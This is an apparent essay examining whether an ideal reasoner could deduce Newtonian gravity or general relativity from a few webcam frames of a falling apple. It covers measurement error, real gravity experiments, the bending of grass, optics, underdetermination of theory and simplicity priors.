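For *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?* (2026), Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo filmed ten two-metre drops of a ball at 120 frames a second. They fitted a quadratic curve to each fall, then discarded frames to imitate slower cameras and fitted the curves again. The standard deviation of the ten values of g was 0.22 m/s² at 120 frames a second and 0.38 m/s², or about 4% of g, at 30 frames a second.

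The 0.22 matches the error calculated for three frames of the apple only by coincidence. A two-metre fall takes 0.64 seconds, so even the 30-frame-per-second version had about 19 frames, and the curve in a long fall is much easier to measure. If errors in individual frames caused the scatter, each position must have been wrong by something like two or three centimetres. That isn't absurd for a ball that moves five centimetres between frames at the end of its fall. With errors of that size, three consecutive frames would give the acceleration to within about ±50 m/s², and the reasoner couldn't tell that the ball was speeding up. The 2% figure therefore applies to a favourable video, one that is sharp and shot from close by.

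The same researchers also timed a pendulum on a half-metre string. Its results were far more consistent, with a standard deviation of only 0.035 m/s², but the average was 9.92 to 9.93 m/s², about 1.2% above the reference value of 9.81, whether the analysis used 10 frames a second or 120. Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo list several possible causes, including the effective length of the pendulum and the calibration of distances in the picture. An error of six millimetres in the length would be enough to explain the difference. More frames reduce random error, but not an error like this, which is the same in every frame.

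### How small the missing effects are

Any reasoner could describe the apple's fall as constant downward acceleration, without a deeper theory. Newton's law of gravity and general relativity both predict small departures from constant acceleration, and a video could directly support either theory only by showing those departures.

Under Newton's law, gravity weakens as 1/r² with distance from the centre of the Earth. The fractional change per metre of height is 2/R, where R is the Earth's radius of 6.4 million metres. This is about 3 parts in 10 million. An inverse-cube law would give 3/R. Telling the two laws apart requires measuring a difference of 1.6 parts in 10 million over a metre, and the apple falls only five centimetres between the first frame and the third.

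General relativity adds corrections of order gh/c² over a height h, where c is the speed of light. For one metre this is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. A larger correction, about 7 parts in 10 billion, applies to the strength of gravity that Newton's law predicts from the Earth's mass and radius. The reasoner would not notice this correction because it only changes the value of g, which the reasoner has to measure anyway.

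The table compares these effects with the error of 0.22 m/s² from one three-frame clip. Averaging N independent clips divides a random error by √N, so the last column gives the number of clips needed to reduce the error to the size of each effect. Two rows concern a pair of apples half a metre apart.

| Effect | Size (m/s²) | Clips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Downward acceleration | 9.8 | 1 |
| Weakening of gravity over one metre of height | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁹ |
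| Convergence of two apples falling towards the Earth's centre | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Pull of one apple on the other | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Relativistic correction over one metre | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10²⁸ |

When the error is as large as the effect, a measurement yields about 0.7 bits of evidence on average. That still leaves a lot of doubt, so these figures are minimums. At ten clips a second with no breaks, 4 × 10²⁸ clips would take about ten billion times the age of the universe.

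The historical evidence for general relativity was also far below a webcam's resolution. titotal gives the unexplained part of Mercury's orbital precession as 38 arcseconds a century. The correct figure is 43, but the difference does not affect the argument. A webcam with a 60-degree field of view has pixels about 340 arcseconds wide, so a century of the anomaly spans about an eighth of a pixel.

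### Why averaging would not help

The first small effect in the table, the weakening of gravity with height, looks almost detectable. Five billion clips would take 16 years, but a reasoner that could locate the apple to 0.003 pixels would need less than a week. If random noise were the only problem, a superintelligence with a webcam and enough time might detect the effect.

The camera can also introduce a systematic error. Many webcams read their sensors one row at a time from top to bottom, so the lower rows record a slightly later moment. If the readout takes 30 milliseconds, a reasoner that treats each frame as a single instant will overestimate the apple's acceleration by about 14%. Every clip has the same error, so averaging a billion of them gives a very precise value that is still 14% too high. The reasoner could treat the readout time as another unknown. It might notice that the falling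 apple looks about 5% too tall, but only if it already knew the apple's true shape.

Other errors are smaller but still much larger than the effect. Air resistance reduces the apple's acceleration by roughly 0.005 m/s², over a thousand times the change in gravity over a metre, and it increases with speed, so it affects the lower part of the fall more. A lens also magnifies some parts of the picture slightly more than others. To attribute a difference of 3 parts in 10 million to gravity, the reasoner would have to know that the lens magnifies the top and bottom of the picture equally to the same precision. No webcam lens is close to that uniform, and the reasoner can't tell from a video of falling apples whether such a difference comes from gravity or the lens.

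A reasoner could reduce these errors by turning the camera upside down, pumping out the air or filming a ruler at different heights, but it can't do these experiments if it only receives frames.

### Two apples

titotal used a pair of apples to argue that the video would actually count against Newton's law of gravity. Two apples falling side by side accelerate equally in the same direction, and not visibly towards each other. To a reasoner that doesn't know about the Earth, this looks like evidence that masses do not attract.

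For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a force of Gm²/r², or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by the mass gives each apple an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal's post gives 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s², less than a tenth of this, apparently because it leaves out the division. With the corrected acceleration, the apples would collide after about 30 hours if they were alone in empty space, not the five days given in the post. In ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, 13 times the distance in the post.

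titotal's conclusion survives the corrections easily. Between the first and third frames, which are a fifteenth of a second apart, each apple would move 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres towards the other, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. The acceleration is eight billion times smaller than the error of the measurement.

But this also weakens the claim that the video is evidence *against* Newton's law. A reasoner that has thought of the law doesn't know the value of G. From seeing no attraction, it can conclude only that G is less than about eight billion times its real value, and even that assumes it knows the masses and distances. If it had spread its prior over many orders of magnitude, this would rule out only the largest values. The law might lose a bit or two of probability, which wouldn't refute it. titotal's complaint that the law needs an enormous unseen planet doesn't depend on the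 second apple.

Air is a bigger problem. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the gravitational pull of the other apple. Averaging over many videos might not remove the effect of the wind, because two apples side by side might change the airflow in a way that consistently draws them together. titotal concludes that distinguishing gravity from the effect of the air is "literally impossible". It is practically impossible for a passive observer with a webcam, but an experimenter could replace the apples with lead balls of the same shape, which would multiply the gravitational force while leaving the airflow much the same.

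There is also a confounder that titotal did not mention. The two apples fall towards the centre of the Earth, so their paths are not quite parallel, and this brings them together about 14,000 times faster than their own attraction does. A reasoner that detected this convergence would have learned something important about the Earth, but it could easily mistake the convergence for a force between the apples.

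### Instruments that do detect them

Physicists have measured gravitational forces much weaker than the pull between two apples. In *Scientists Measure Gravitational Pull Between The Smallest Objects Yet*, Starr (2026) reports that a Chinese team led by Shan-Qing Yang measured the attraction between two silicon wafers weighing 7.6 milligrams each. When the wafers were closest together, the force was 471 attonewtons, nearly 6,000 times weaker than the force between the apples.

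Yang's team used a later version of the torsion balance that the English scientist Henry Cavendish used in 1797 and 1798 to measure gravity between objects in a laboratory for the first time. Cavendish hung a 1.8-metre wooden rod horizontally from a wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed two 158 kg lead balls nearby. The Earth's gravity, which dominates every video of a falling apple, pulls the small balls straight down and so doesn't turn the rod. The large balls pull the small ones sideways with a force of about a fifty-millionth of the small balls' weight, which twists the wire until its resistance balances the pull.

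The wire was so easy to twist that the rod took 7 to 15 minutes to swing back and forth, and even a tiny steady force moved it visibly. The ends of Cavendish's rod moved by two or three millimetres, and he could read their position to a quarter of a millimetre. The rod turned by about 0.16 degrees. titotal gives the rotation as a fifty-millionth of a degree, possibly by confusing it with the ratio of the forces. To keep away draughts, Cavendish enclosed the balance in a wooden box inside a closed shed and watched it through telescopes in the wall.

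The team behind the silicon experiment took many more precautions. They mounted 16 wafers on a wheel that turned once every ten minutes, so that the signal repeated at a known rate, and put everything in a vacuum with a gold-coated membrane to block electric forces. *Measurement of Gravitational Coupling between Millimeter-Sized Masses* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which physicists moved one gold sphere back and forth near another. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Measure the Gravitational Force between the Smallest Masses Yet*, they had to check that the recoil of the moving sphere wasn't rocking the table at the same rate. titotal's remark that an experiment like Cavendish's "cannot be conducted by accident" seems fair.

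Even these instruments have systematic errors that averaging doesn't fix, and decades of careful work by people who could redesign their equipment haven't removed them. In April 2026 the US standards laboratory NIST announced the result of a ten-year measurement of G, in which a colleague had hidden the true value from the lead physicist so that he couldn't unconsciously steer towards the expected answer. The result was 0.0235% below that of a French experiment with the same design, far more than their stated errors could explain. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, analysed the 16 earlier measurements behind the official value. If their stated errors were correct, the chance of so much disagreement among them would be about 10⁻³³. The committee that recommends the value therefore multiplies the errors by 3.9.

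Clocks can detect the relativistic effect. General relativity predicts that a clock raised by a height h runs faster by the fraction gh/c². *Resolving the gravitational redshift within a millimeter atomic sample* (Bothwell, Kennedy et al., 2021) describes a test using about 100,000 strontium atoms in a column one millimetre tall. The test compared the frequencies at which atoms at different heights absorbed laser light. Ten days of measurements gave a fractional change of 9.8 × 10⁻²⁰ per millimetre, with an error of 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰, compared with a predicted 10.9 × 10⁻²⁰.

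Averaging worked here because the two halves of the column shared a laser, so its fluctuations cancelled, and because the team had measured and corrected for magnetic fields and collisions between atoms. The random error in comparing the halves was 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after one second and fell with the square root of time for 92 hours. If random error were the only limit, the difference in their rates could be measured within a second for two such clocks a metre apart. Kim, Aeppli and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Coherence of 2 minutes and Instability of 1.5E-18 at 1 s*, have since halved the noise of a single clock at the same laboratory, cutting the averaging time to about a quarter.

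In a similar test over one centimetre, most of the error was systematic. Zheng, Dolde and colleagues (2022), in *A lab-based test of the gravitational redshift with a miniature clock network*, measured a change of 12.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ per centimetre, with a random error of 0.7 and a systematic error of 2.5 in the same units. Running the experiment for another year would have reduced the random error, but the total error would not have changed much.

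The newest comparison used clocks in two German cities, joined by 940 kilometres of optical fibre. Nosske, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) found in *Test of gravitational redshift by optical clocks at different latitudes* that the gravitational effect agrees with general relativity to about 5 parts in 100,000. To calculate the theory's prediction, they needed satellite positions, levelling surveys and a model of the Earth's gravity field. Uncertainty in that model added nearly as much to the final error as the clocks did.

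## What grass, light and shadow add

After titotal's post appeared, a LessWrong reader asked GPT-4 to play a superintelligence watching an apple through a webcam. The reader concluded that the fall provides only a minuscule fraction of the useful data, and that shadows, glints and colours provide far more. On this view, the superintelligence would use light to work out Maxwell's equations and then relativity. If so, it hardly matters that a webcam can't detect the tiny departures from constant acceleration. Yudkowsky also considered evidence other than the fall, writing that one frame of a bent blade of grass might be enough for a guess.

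### How far a blade bends

A sheet of paper slid over the edge of a desk starts to droop once the overhang reaches a certain length. *Elasticity and Stability of Shape Changing Structures* (2018) uses this example to introduce the balance between weight and stiffness, which also determines how far curly hair hangs down.

Suppose a blade of grass grows out sideways. It has length L, width w, thickness h and density ρ, so its weight is ρgwhL. The weight acts on average halfway along, which gives a torque of ½ρgwhL² at the base. The blade resists with a torque equal to its curvature times its bending stiffness B. For a flat strip, B = Ewh³/12, where E measures how hard the material is to stretch. The curvature at the base is therefore ρgwhL²/2B, and over a length L it adds up to an angle proportional to

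N = ρgwhL³/B = 12ρgL³/(Eh²)

N has no units, and the width has cancelled out. For small bends, the tip tilts by N/6 radians and drops by N/8 of the blade's length. *Are leaves optimally designed for self-support?* (Tadrist and Darbois Texier, 2016) uses the tilt formula for palm leaves, and *Mechanics of pressurized cellular sheets* (Chandler, Ferria and colleagues, 2024) gives the drop.

A still image can reveal N at best. If gravity and stiffness both doubled, the image would stay the same. On the Moon, a blade with a sixth of the stiffness would droop exactly like one on Earth. A reasoner could work out gravity from a good guess at the stiffness, but real leaves vary too much in stiffness to allow one. Tadrist and Darbois Texier found values of the stiffness E from 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ pascals. A blade 10 centimetres long and 0.2 millimetres thick would be nearly straight at the top of that range,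 where N is about 0.3, and completely limp at 10⁸ pascals, where N is about 30.

Experiments confirm that a shape reveals little. In *The physics of crêpes*, Marzin, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) folded plastic strips of different thicknesses over themselves without creasing them. Each fold was about as high as the length at which N equals 1. When the researchers divided each strip's measurements by that length, all the strips had the same shape.

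A moving blade is more informative. When Marzin and colleagues let folded rubbery sheets spring open, the peak speed was about 2.9√(gℓ), where ℓ is the same length. If the apple brushed a blade of grass, the reasoner could calculate g in pixels per frame squared from the blade's shape and speed. The apple's fall already gives g, but if the two values agreed, this would be some evidence that all bodies fall alike, which one apple can't provide. The test would be crude, since the researchers' rough theory predicted a coefficient of 2.1 instead of 2.9.

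### Wind, growth and water

All of this assumes that weight bends the blade. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze exerts a pressure of about 5 newtons per square metre. The blade in the example weighs 2 newtons per square metre of its surface, so a breeze that hits it face-on pushes harder than gravity does.

The blade may also have grown into a curve. To separate the effects of growth and weight, Tadrist and Darbois Texier clamped freshly cut palm leaves, hung known masses from the tips and measured how much the curvature changed. They also describe a simpler test, turning a leaf upside down to see whether its shape changes. In one species, gravity did not affect the shape of the mature leaves. They estimate that leaves shorter than about 23 centimetres are generally stiffer than they need to be to hold themselves up, and most blades in a lawn are shorter than that. *How two-dimensional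 bending can extraordinarily stiffen thin sheets* (2016) adds that genes control a leaf's curvature, which affects its stiffness.

Many soft plants wilt when dry because water pressure in their cells helps hold them up. In the model by Chandler and colleagues, the stiffness of a layer of water-filled cells rises roughly in proportion to the pressure. If the top and bottom of the layer differ, a change in pressure also curls the leaf. A reasoner could therefore mistake drooping caused by dry weather for the effect of stronger gravity.

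titotal allows that a reasoner could model grass as uniform sheets with some "sticking force" and find that the shapes come out right only with a downward pull. That seems correct, and it is a real discovery for a mind that has seen one picture. But as titotal says, the reasoner wouldn't know the grass's density or what holds it up, which depends on structures inside cells that no webcam can see.

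### Why grass might suggest general relativity

Yudkowsky didn't explain why he chose grass. The most charitable guess is that he was thinking of the equivalence principle, which says that within a small region, gravity is indistinguishable from acceleration of the surroundings. Lecture notes from Ohio State University illustrate it with a person in a sealed box who drops an apple and watches it fall at the usual rate. No experiment inside the box can show whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space.

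In Newton's account of the grass, gravity pulls down, the ground pushes up, and the two balance. In Einstein's account, gravity is not a force, so only the ground pushes. It accelerates the grass upwards relative to free fall, and the tip lags behind the base like the end of a fishing rod jerked upwards. The blade is then a simple accelerometer, much like the one in a phone, which reads g when the phone is on a table and zero while it falls. A mind that already knew the geometry of curved spaces might find it natural that an object at rest is under strain and a falling one isn't.

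This is a good reason to think of Einstein's theory, but the picture is no evidence for it over Newton's, because both predict the same bend. The equivalence principle implies that a photograph of grass can't distinguish a planet from an accelerating box in flat spacetime. MathPages' *Controversies Over the Equivalence Principle* quotes Einstein making the same point about a falling body. General relativity adds curvature, which shows up only when free fall differs from place to place, as it does for two apples that converge as they fall towards the Earth's centre.

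*That Alien Message* has a counterpart to the blade of grass. After the first grid, the story's physicists speculate about which balanced forces could hold the objects still. Most of them find such theories contrived, and the second grid proves the doubters right.

### Three dimensions and a distant lamp

The proposals about light in the 2022 and 2023 LessWrong threads build on one another, and the early steps are strong. In 2022 a commenter suggested that the reasoner would try treating the pixels as a view of a three-dimensional scene. A ray tracer, a program that follows straight lines from a viewpoint to simple shapes, can fit into 35 lines of JavaScript. The commenter expected a red sphere, a green plane and a lamp to describe the pixels in fewer bits than a flat red disc with complicated shading.

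Motion strengthens the case for three dimensions. As titotal describes, when an apple turns, marks near the middle move further than marks near the edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the other. If an apple 60 pixels across turns by 10 degrees between frames, a mark at the centre moves about 5 pixels, and one two-thirds of the way round to the edge moves about 2. The apple also hides the grass behind it. These clues make three dimensions very likely, but they don't give the size of anything, and a ray tracer could produce them without containing any masses or forces.

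Knowing that space has three dimensions makes Newton's law of gravity a little more plausible. One of titotal's readers pointed out that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point weakens as 1/r². titotal agreed that this makes the law worth considering, though the frames still provide no way to test it.

Shadows allow the reasoner to estimate a minimum distance and size for the light source. The Sun is about half a degree wide, so the shadow of something a metre above the ground has a blurred edge about 9 millimetres across, or 9 pixels if each pixel covers a millimetre. From this blur, the reasoner can work out that the source is about 107 times further away than it is wide. A one-centimetre lamp a metre away would blur a nearby shadow by a similar amount, but the shadows of separate objects would spread apart. If the shadows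 of two objects half a metre apart are parallel to within a tenth of a degree, the source must be at least about 300 metres away, and so nearly 3 metres wide or more.

That is an impressive deduction from a picture of a lawn, though it falls short of the real distance by a factor of 500 million. A 2023 commenter wanted to infer further that the light source is falling too, or that a large, distant, bright object is evidence of attraction. The frames show neither. Between the first frame and the third, the Earth's rotation moves the shadow of an object a metre above the ground by about 5 micrometres, but this shift isn't evidence of how the Sun and Earth attract each other.

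### What three colour filters record

A lens bends blue light slightly more than red, so the red, green and blue pictures differ a little in size and sharp edges have coloured fringes. This is called chromatic aberration. From the fringes, the reasoner could put the three channels in order and work out whether green lies closer to red or to blue. It could reasonably guess that the channels measure one kind of thing at three settings, but the fringes don't show that the setting is a wavelength, or even that light is a wave. Lens makers try to cancel the fringes, and many cameras remove what is left in software.

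The 2022 commenter hoped that colours and fringes together would reveal the spectrum of sunlight, meaning how its brightness varies with wavelength. It is close to a black-body curve, the spectrum of an object that glows only because it is hot. Max Planck's formula for that curve, published in 1900, was the beginning of quantum theory, so this would be a valuable clue. But the camera records only three numbers at each pixel, and each number is a sum over all wavelengths:

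channel value = Σ (light from the source × fraction the surface reflects × sensitivity of the filter)

All three factors are unknown functions of wavelength. Very different spectra can give the same three sums, which is how a screen produces yellow from red and green light.

The colour of sunlight comes close to revealing that Planck's formula is right and the older classical one is wrong. For an object at 5,800 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the Sun's surface, Planck's formula gives light about as bright at 450 nanometres as at 600, while the classical formula gives light about three times brighter at 450. A camera with known filters, pointed at a white card, would easily show the difference. A reasoner that doesn't know the filters can make the classical formula fit by assuming that the blue filter is a third as sensitive as it really is. Most webcams also rescale the three colour channels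 automatically to make white objects look white. titotal also objects that the curve depends on temperature, a concept the reasoner doesn't have. An ideal reasoner could introduce temperature as one more unknown constant, so the missing spectrum is the bigger problem.

Another suggestion was that a sensitive camera might pick up spectral lines, the narrow gaps in sunlight where atoms have absorbed particular wavelengths. The strongest hydrogen line in the visible range removes about as much light as a gap 0.4 nanometres wide. A colour filter lets through a band of roughly 100 nanometres, so the line dims the red channel by about 0.4%. The dimming is almost uniform across the picture, and a slightly less sensitive filter would have the same effect.

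### From light to relativity

Even a complete spectrum would not lead directly to Maxwell's equations. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell identified light as an electromagnetic wave because two constants from electrical experiments gave a speed close to the measured speed of light. A garden video doesn't provide those constants or the speed of light.

The glare on wet grass and on drops on the apple is the best optical clue. Water reflects about 2% of the light that hits it head-on and far more at a shallow angle, and Maxwell's equations predict exactly how much. But Augustin-Jean Fresnel derived the same formulas in 1823 from a theory of light as vibrations in an elastic material, without any electricity. Light waves also spread as they pass through the lens, but this is hard to see. For an opening 2 millimetres wide, it blurs the image by about a fifth of a webcam pixel, less than ordinary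 lens defects do.

Special relativity needs a finite speed that is the same for all observers. Light crosses a three-metre scene in 10 nanoseconds, so it could cross half a million times during a 5-millisecond exposure, and everything in the frame appears to happen at once. The reasoner could look for a delay between the apple and its shadow. If the apple moves at 0.9 metres per second and positions are accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, it could time the shadow to about a tenth of a millisecond. If the shadow falls a metre away and shows no delay, light must travel faster than about 10 kilometres per second, a limit 30,000 times below the true value. The derivation of special relativity from symmetry does not fix the speed that all observers share, and the frames are consistent with an infinite one.

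One commenter proposed inferring a speed limit without measuring anything. If speed were unlimited, the commenter argued, some civilisation would already have spread everywhere and rearranged the universe, so the ordinary look of the garden suggests a limit. The argument is ingenious, but it relies on guesses about how civilisations behave, which are much less certain than the physics.

The last step, from special to general relativity, again requires evidence about gravity. General relativity predicts that light falls like everything else. In 10 nanoseconds, light falls 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a third of the width of a proton.

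A stronger argument starts from the existence of apples and grass. One of titotal's readers argued that they could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because they depend on chemistry, and that a reasoner simulating many possible laws would favour those that produce life. Stable atoms are indeed evidence for quantum mechanics, because under classical laws an electron circling a nucleus would radiate away its energy and spiral inwards in about 10⁻¹¹ seconds. They are hardly evidence for general relativity, since chemistry works the same in flat spacetime. But a reasoner that had reached quantum field theory could then find general relativity by the particle-physics route that Byrnes had in mind.

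This may be the best way to defend the apple claim for an ideal reasoner. It requires programs that build apples from atoms to have more weight than programs that start with ready-made apples. For three frames of one apple, they probably don't, because a program can generate an image of an apple without modeling atoms. A reasoner with limited computing power would also have to simulate a lawn from the laws of atoms, which no one can do.

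### Better cameras and a view of the sky

A spectrograph, which spreads light out by wavelength, would add much more than extra pixels or less noise. The wavelengths of hydrogen's two strongest visible lines are in the ratio 27 to 20, and in 1885 Johann Balmer found a short formula for the visible lines from four of them. A reasoner that could see these lines would have several precise numbers that a very short program explains, the kind of data an ideal reasoner uses best. In the 2023 thread, titotal accepted that a spectrograph and the bending of light might lead to the guess that light comes in packets, but doubted that this would help with gravity. Sunlight carries a trace of general relativity, because climbing out of the Sun's gravity lengthens its wavelengths by 2 parts in a million. Moving gas on the Sun's surface produces shifts of a similar size, so the reasoner would need to model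 that gas too.

An extremely fast camera would help with special relativity. At a billion frames a second, a pulse of light moves 30 centimetres between frames, so its speed would be obvious. The reasoner would still have to learn that observers measure the same speed of light however they are moving.

A view of the night sky would provide more evidence for Newton's law of gravity, but only in a much longer recording. In the fifteenth of a second between the first frame and the third, the sky turns by one arcsecond, a tiny fraction of a pixel. Over several years, a webcam sensitive enough to show planets could record their positions to about half an arcminute by locating each one to a tenth of a pixel. That is more precise than the naked-eye measurements behind Kepler's laws, which were Newton's starting point.

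Evidence for general relativity would still require a telescope. titotal notes that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-hundredth of a webcam pixel. Astronomers measure this by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse and comparing their positions with those of the same stars at another time of year. A single image from a space telescope can show a more striking effect, since some galaxy clusters bend the light of galaxies behind them into long arcs. The arcs would be excellent evidence that mass bends light, but Newton's theory also predicts bending, half as much, if light consists of particles. A reasoner that didn't know the cluster's mass could make Newton's theory fit the arcs by assuming twice the mass.

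The scene could matter more than the camera. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan wanted the aliens in one of his stories to discover physics with experiments about as simple as Galileo's. He thought they could reach Newton's theory of gravity but probably not Einstein's, until he calculated that the two differ enough close to a black hole to notice without sophisticated instruments. The quantity GM/rc², which sets the size of such effects, is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the Earth's surface and one half at the edge of a non-spinning black hole.

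## Different laws that fit the same frames

Data underdetermine a theory when they fit several incompatible theories equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and several other combinations. Similarly, three frames of a falling apple rule out any law under which the apple would hover, but the remaining laws give different predictions for almost everything outside the picture.

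### Duhem, Quine and Goodman

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued at the start of the twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis in isolation. To predict anything, they have to combine it with assumptions about their instruments and surroundings, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's law.

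The reasoner at the webcam has the same problem. If a fourth frame shows the apple slightly too high for constant acceleration, the reasoner could give up constant acceleration, or assume that there was a gust of wind or that the camera took the picture early. An ideal reasoner handles this better than people do, because each of its hypotheses covers the law, the wind and the camera together, and it compares these hypotheses by length and fit. But it can then choose a false law because that law comes with a shorter account of the camera.

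In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none can conclude that the houses aren't there, that they were wrong about what brick looks like, or that they are hallucinating. Quine thought people choose among these explanations by favoring simplicity and familiarity, and by changing their existing beliefs as little as possible. A reasoner that has seen only three frames has hardly any earlier beliefs to protect, so it has to rely on simplicity.

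Several theories can also fit when no prediction has failed. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. If a formula y(t) gives the apple's position in frames taken at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, then so does

y(t) + k(t − t₁)(t − t₂)(t − t₃)

for any number k, because the added term is zero at all three times. A fourth frame would eliminate nearly all of these curves, and infinitely many others would still fit. John Stuart Mill worried in the nineteenth century that there are probably a thousand further hypotheses that human minds are "unfitted to conceive". An ideal reasoner doesn't have this blind spot, since it considers every computable hypothesis, but it then has to rank them all.

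More data would settle some of these questions but not others. In an example made famous by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity, so no observation could show which is true. By contrast, observations of planetary orbits easily distinguish an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law, although webcam footage can't. Norton (2003) stresses this distinction in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*. He considers it speculation that *all possible* evidence leaves every theory open, but he accepts that the evidence at hand often does. That weaker point is enough to threaten the apple claim, in which the reasoner has only three frames.

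The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known puzzle about rival predictions. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue". Hutter lists the puzzle in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), because the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue becomes the simpler one when "grue" is a basic word.

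Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions. This can't help a reasoner that has never predicted anything, so its preference for some words over others has to come from its reference machine.

### The rivals for the apple

titotal proposed several alternatives to Newtonian gravity, and readers of the post added others. All of them can reproduce the same three frames.

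| Rival | Account of the fall | What would test it against Newtonian gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push | A downward force of the same strength at every height | Gravity at two heights |
| Accelerating room | The camera and grass accelerate upwards and the apple doesn't | Whether two falling apples converge |
| Hidden charge | A property other than mass determines the pull on each object | Objects made of different materials |
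| Other powers of distance | Masses attract as 1/r³, for example, or equally at all distances | Planetary orbits |
| Table of pixels | The world is a stored list of pixel values | A fourth frame |
| Animation | An artist chose where to draw the apple in each frame | Events the artist didn't plan |

titotal also suggested that falling might need no cause, and that objects naturally accelerate downwards until something stops them. This sounds primitive, but it is closer to Einstein than to Newton, since in general relativity no force acts on a falling apple.

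Newtonian gravity depends on mass, which the frames don't show. One reader of the post asked how a superintelligence could work out the apple's mass from a couple of frames, when for all it knows the object is like a helium balloon. If all bodies fall alike, a superintelligence can't infer the apple's mass from the way it falls.

### What a preference for short laws can settle

The usual reply to underdetermination is that theories can fit the data equally well without being equally probable. Norton points out that most accounts of inductive reasoning allow this. For an ideal reasoner, the difference comes from the theories' prior probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects 4 next. The next number could be 5 if the builder used only primes and counted 1 as prime, but that rule is more complicated. Even a friend who has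 seen that the next house is number 5 may reasonably think 4 is missing for some other reason.

A preference for short hypotheses counts heavily against the plain table of pixels, because the table is at least 15 million bits longer than a well-compressed version of the three frames. The table also predicts nothing about a fourth frame.

A compressed table is a much stronger rival because it stores mainly the scene and the noise, which every hypothesis has to describe somehow. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which the supposed rival to a theory is just a list of the theory's observable consequences. Kyle Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, objects that offering such a list changes the subject, because the original worry was about rival accounts of how nature works behind the appearances. This is a good reply to a philosopher, but it doesn't help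 here because Solomonoff induction gives weight to any program that prints the data, whether or not the program describes a world.

Grue-like laws get low probability on an ordinary machine because they need longer programs. Suppose a program makes the apple fall normally for three frames and hover from the fourth. It needs the normal law, the number of a frame and an instruction to hover. If the additions take 30 bits, the odds are about a billion to one in favor of the normal law. The three frames don't change those odds, because both laws fit them, but a fourth frame showing the apple still falling would rule out the hovering law.

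The constant push probably ranks above Newton's law of gravity, because Newton's law requires an unseen planet, which adds bits without improving the fit. One of titotal's readers thought the planet was no great stretch, since any sensible mind would assume that the world continues beyond the picture, and whoever thinks of masses attracting each other will soon think of planets. That seems right about what the reasoner could imagine, but the planet would still add bits. A view of the Moon would reverse the ranking. Unlike a constant push, an inverse-square law explains why the Moon accelerates towards the Earth at only 0.0027 m/s², about 1/3,600 of the apple's acceleration.

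The prior barely distinguishes the constant push from the accelerating room. Both programs give the apple an acceleration of g relative to the ground and differ only in whether the apple or the ground accelerates, so their lengths should be within a few bits of each other.

The hidden-charge theory gets worse with more data. For three frames of one apple, it is as simple as the constant push, because each needs only one number. The charge theory needs the ratio of charge to mass, and the constant push needs the acceleration. But suppose other kinds of object fall in later frames, and all accelerate equally to within 2%. The charge theory must then specify a new ratio for each kind, which takes 5 or 6 bits, unless it adds a rule that charge is always proportional to mass. Without that rule, after twenty kinds of object, its description is more than 100 bits longer than that of the constant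 push.

A preference for simpler laws helps in choosing the power of distance, because an inverse-square law follows naturally from three-dimensional space. Newton's law can be written as ∇²φ = 4πGρ, which doesn't specify a power of distance. In a space of n dimensions, this equation gives a force that weakens as 1/rⁿ⁻¹. A reasoner that has already worked out that space has three dimensions therefore gets the exponent 2 without further assumptions, while an inverse-cube law requires more. The frames themselves provide less than 10⁻¹³ bits of evidence for distinguishing the two laws.

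### Curved spacetime without Einstein

Byrnes argued that a mind fluent in curved geometry might think of general relativity early. But treating falling as geometry doesn't single out that theory. Newton-Cartan theory, a version of Newton's theory that Cartan and the mathematician Kurt Friedrichs developed in the 1920s, also describes gravity as curved spacetime.

In Newton's account, a force accelerates the apple down the slope of a potential φ. In Newton-Cartan theory, no force acts on the apple, which follows the straightest path available. If y is its height, the rule for a straight path is

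d²y/dt² + ∂φ/∂y = 0

Near the ground, ∂φ/∂y is just g. Newton would move that term to the other side and call it a force, while Cartan made it part of the geometry. Matter then determines the curvature through

R_tt = 4πGρ

where R_tt is the entry for the time direction in a table describing curvature, and the other entries are zero. Written out, this is Newton's equation for φ again. All clocks agree in this theory, and nothing limits how fast objects can move.

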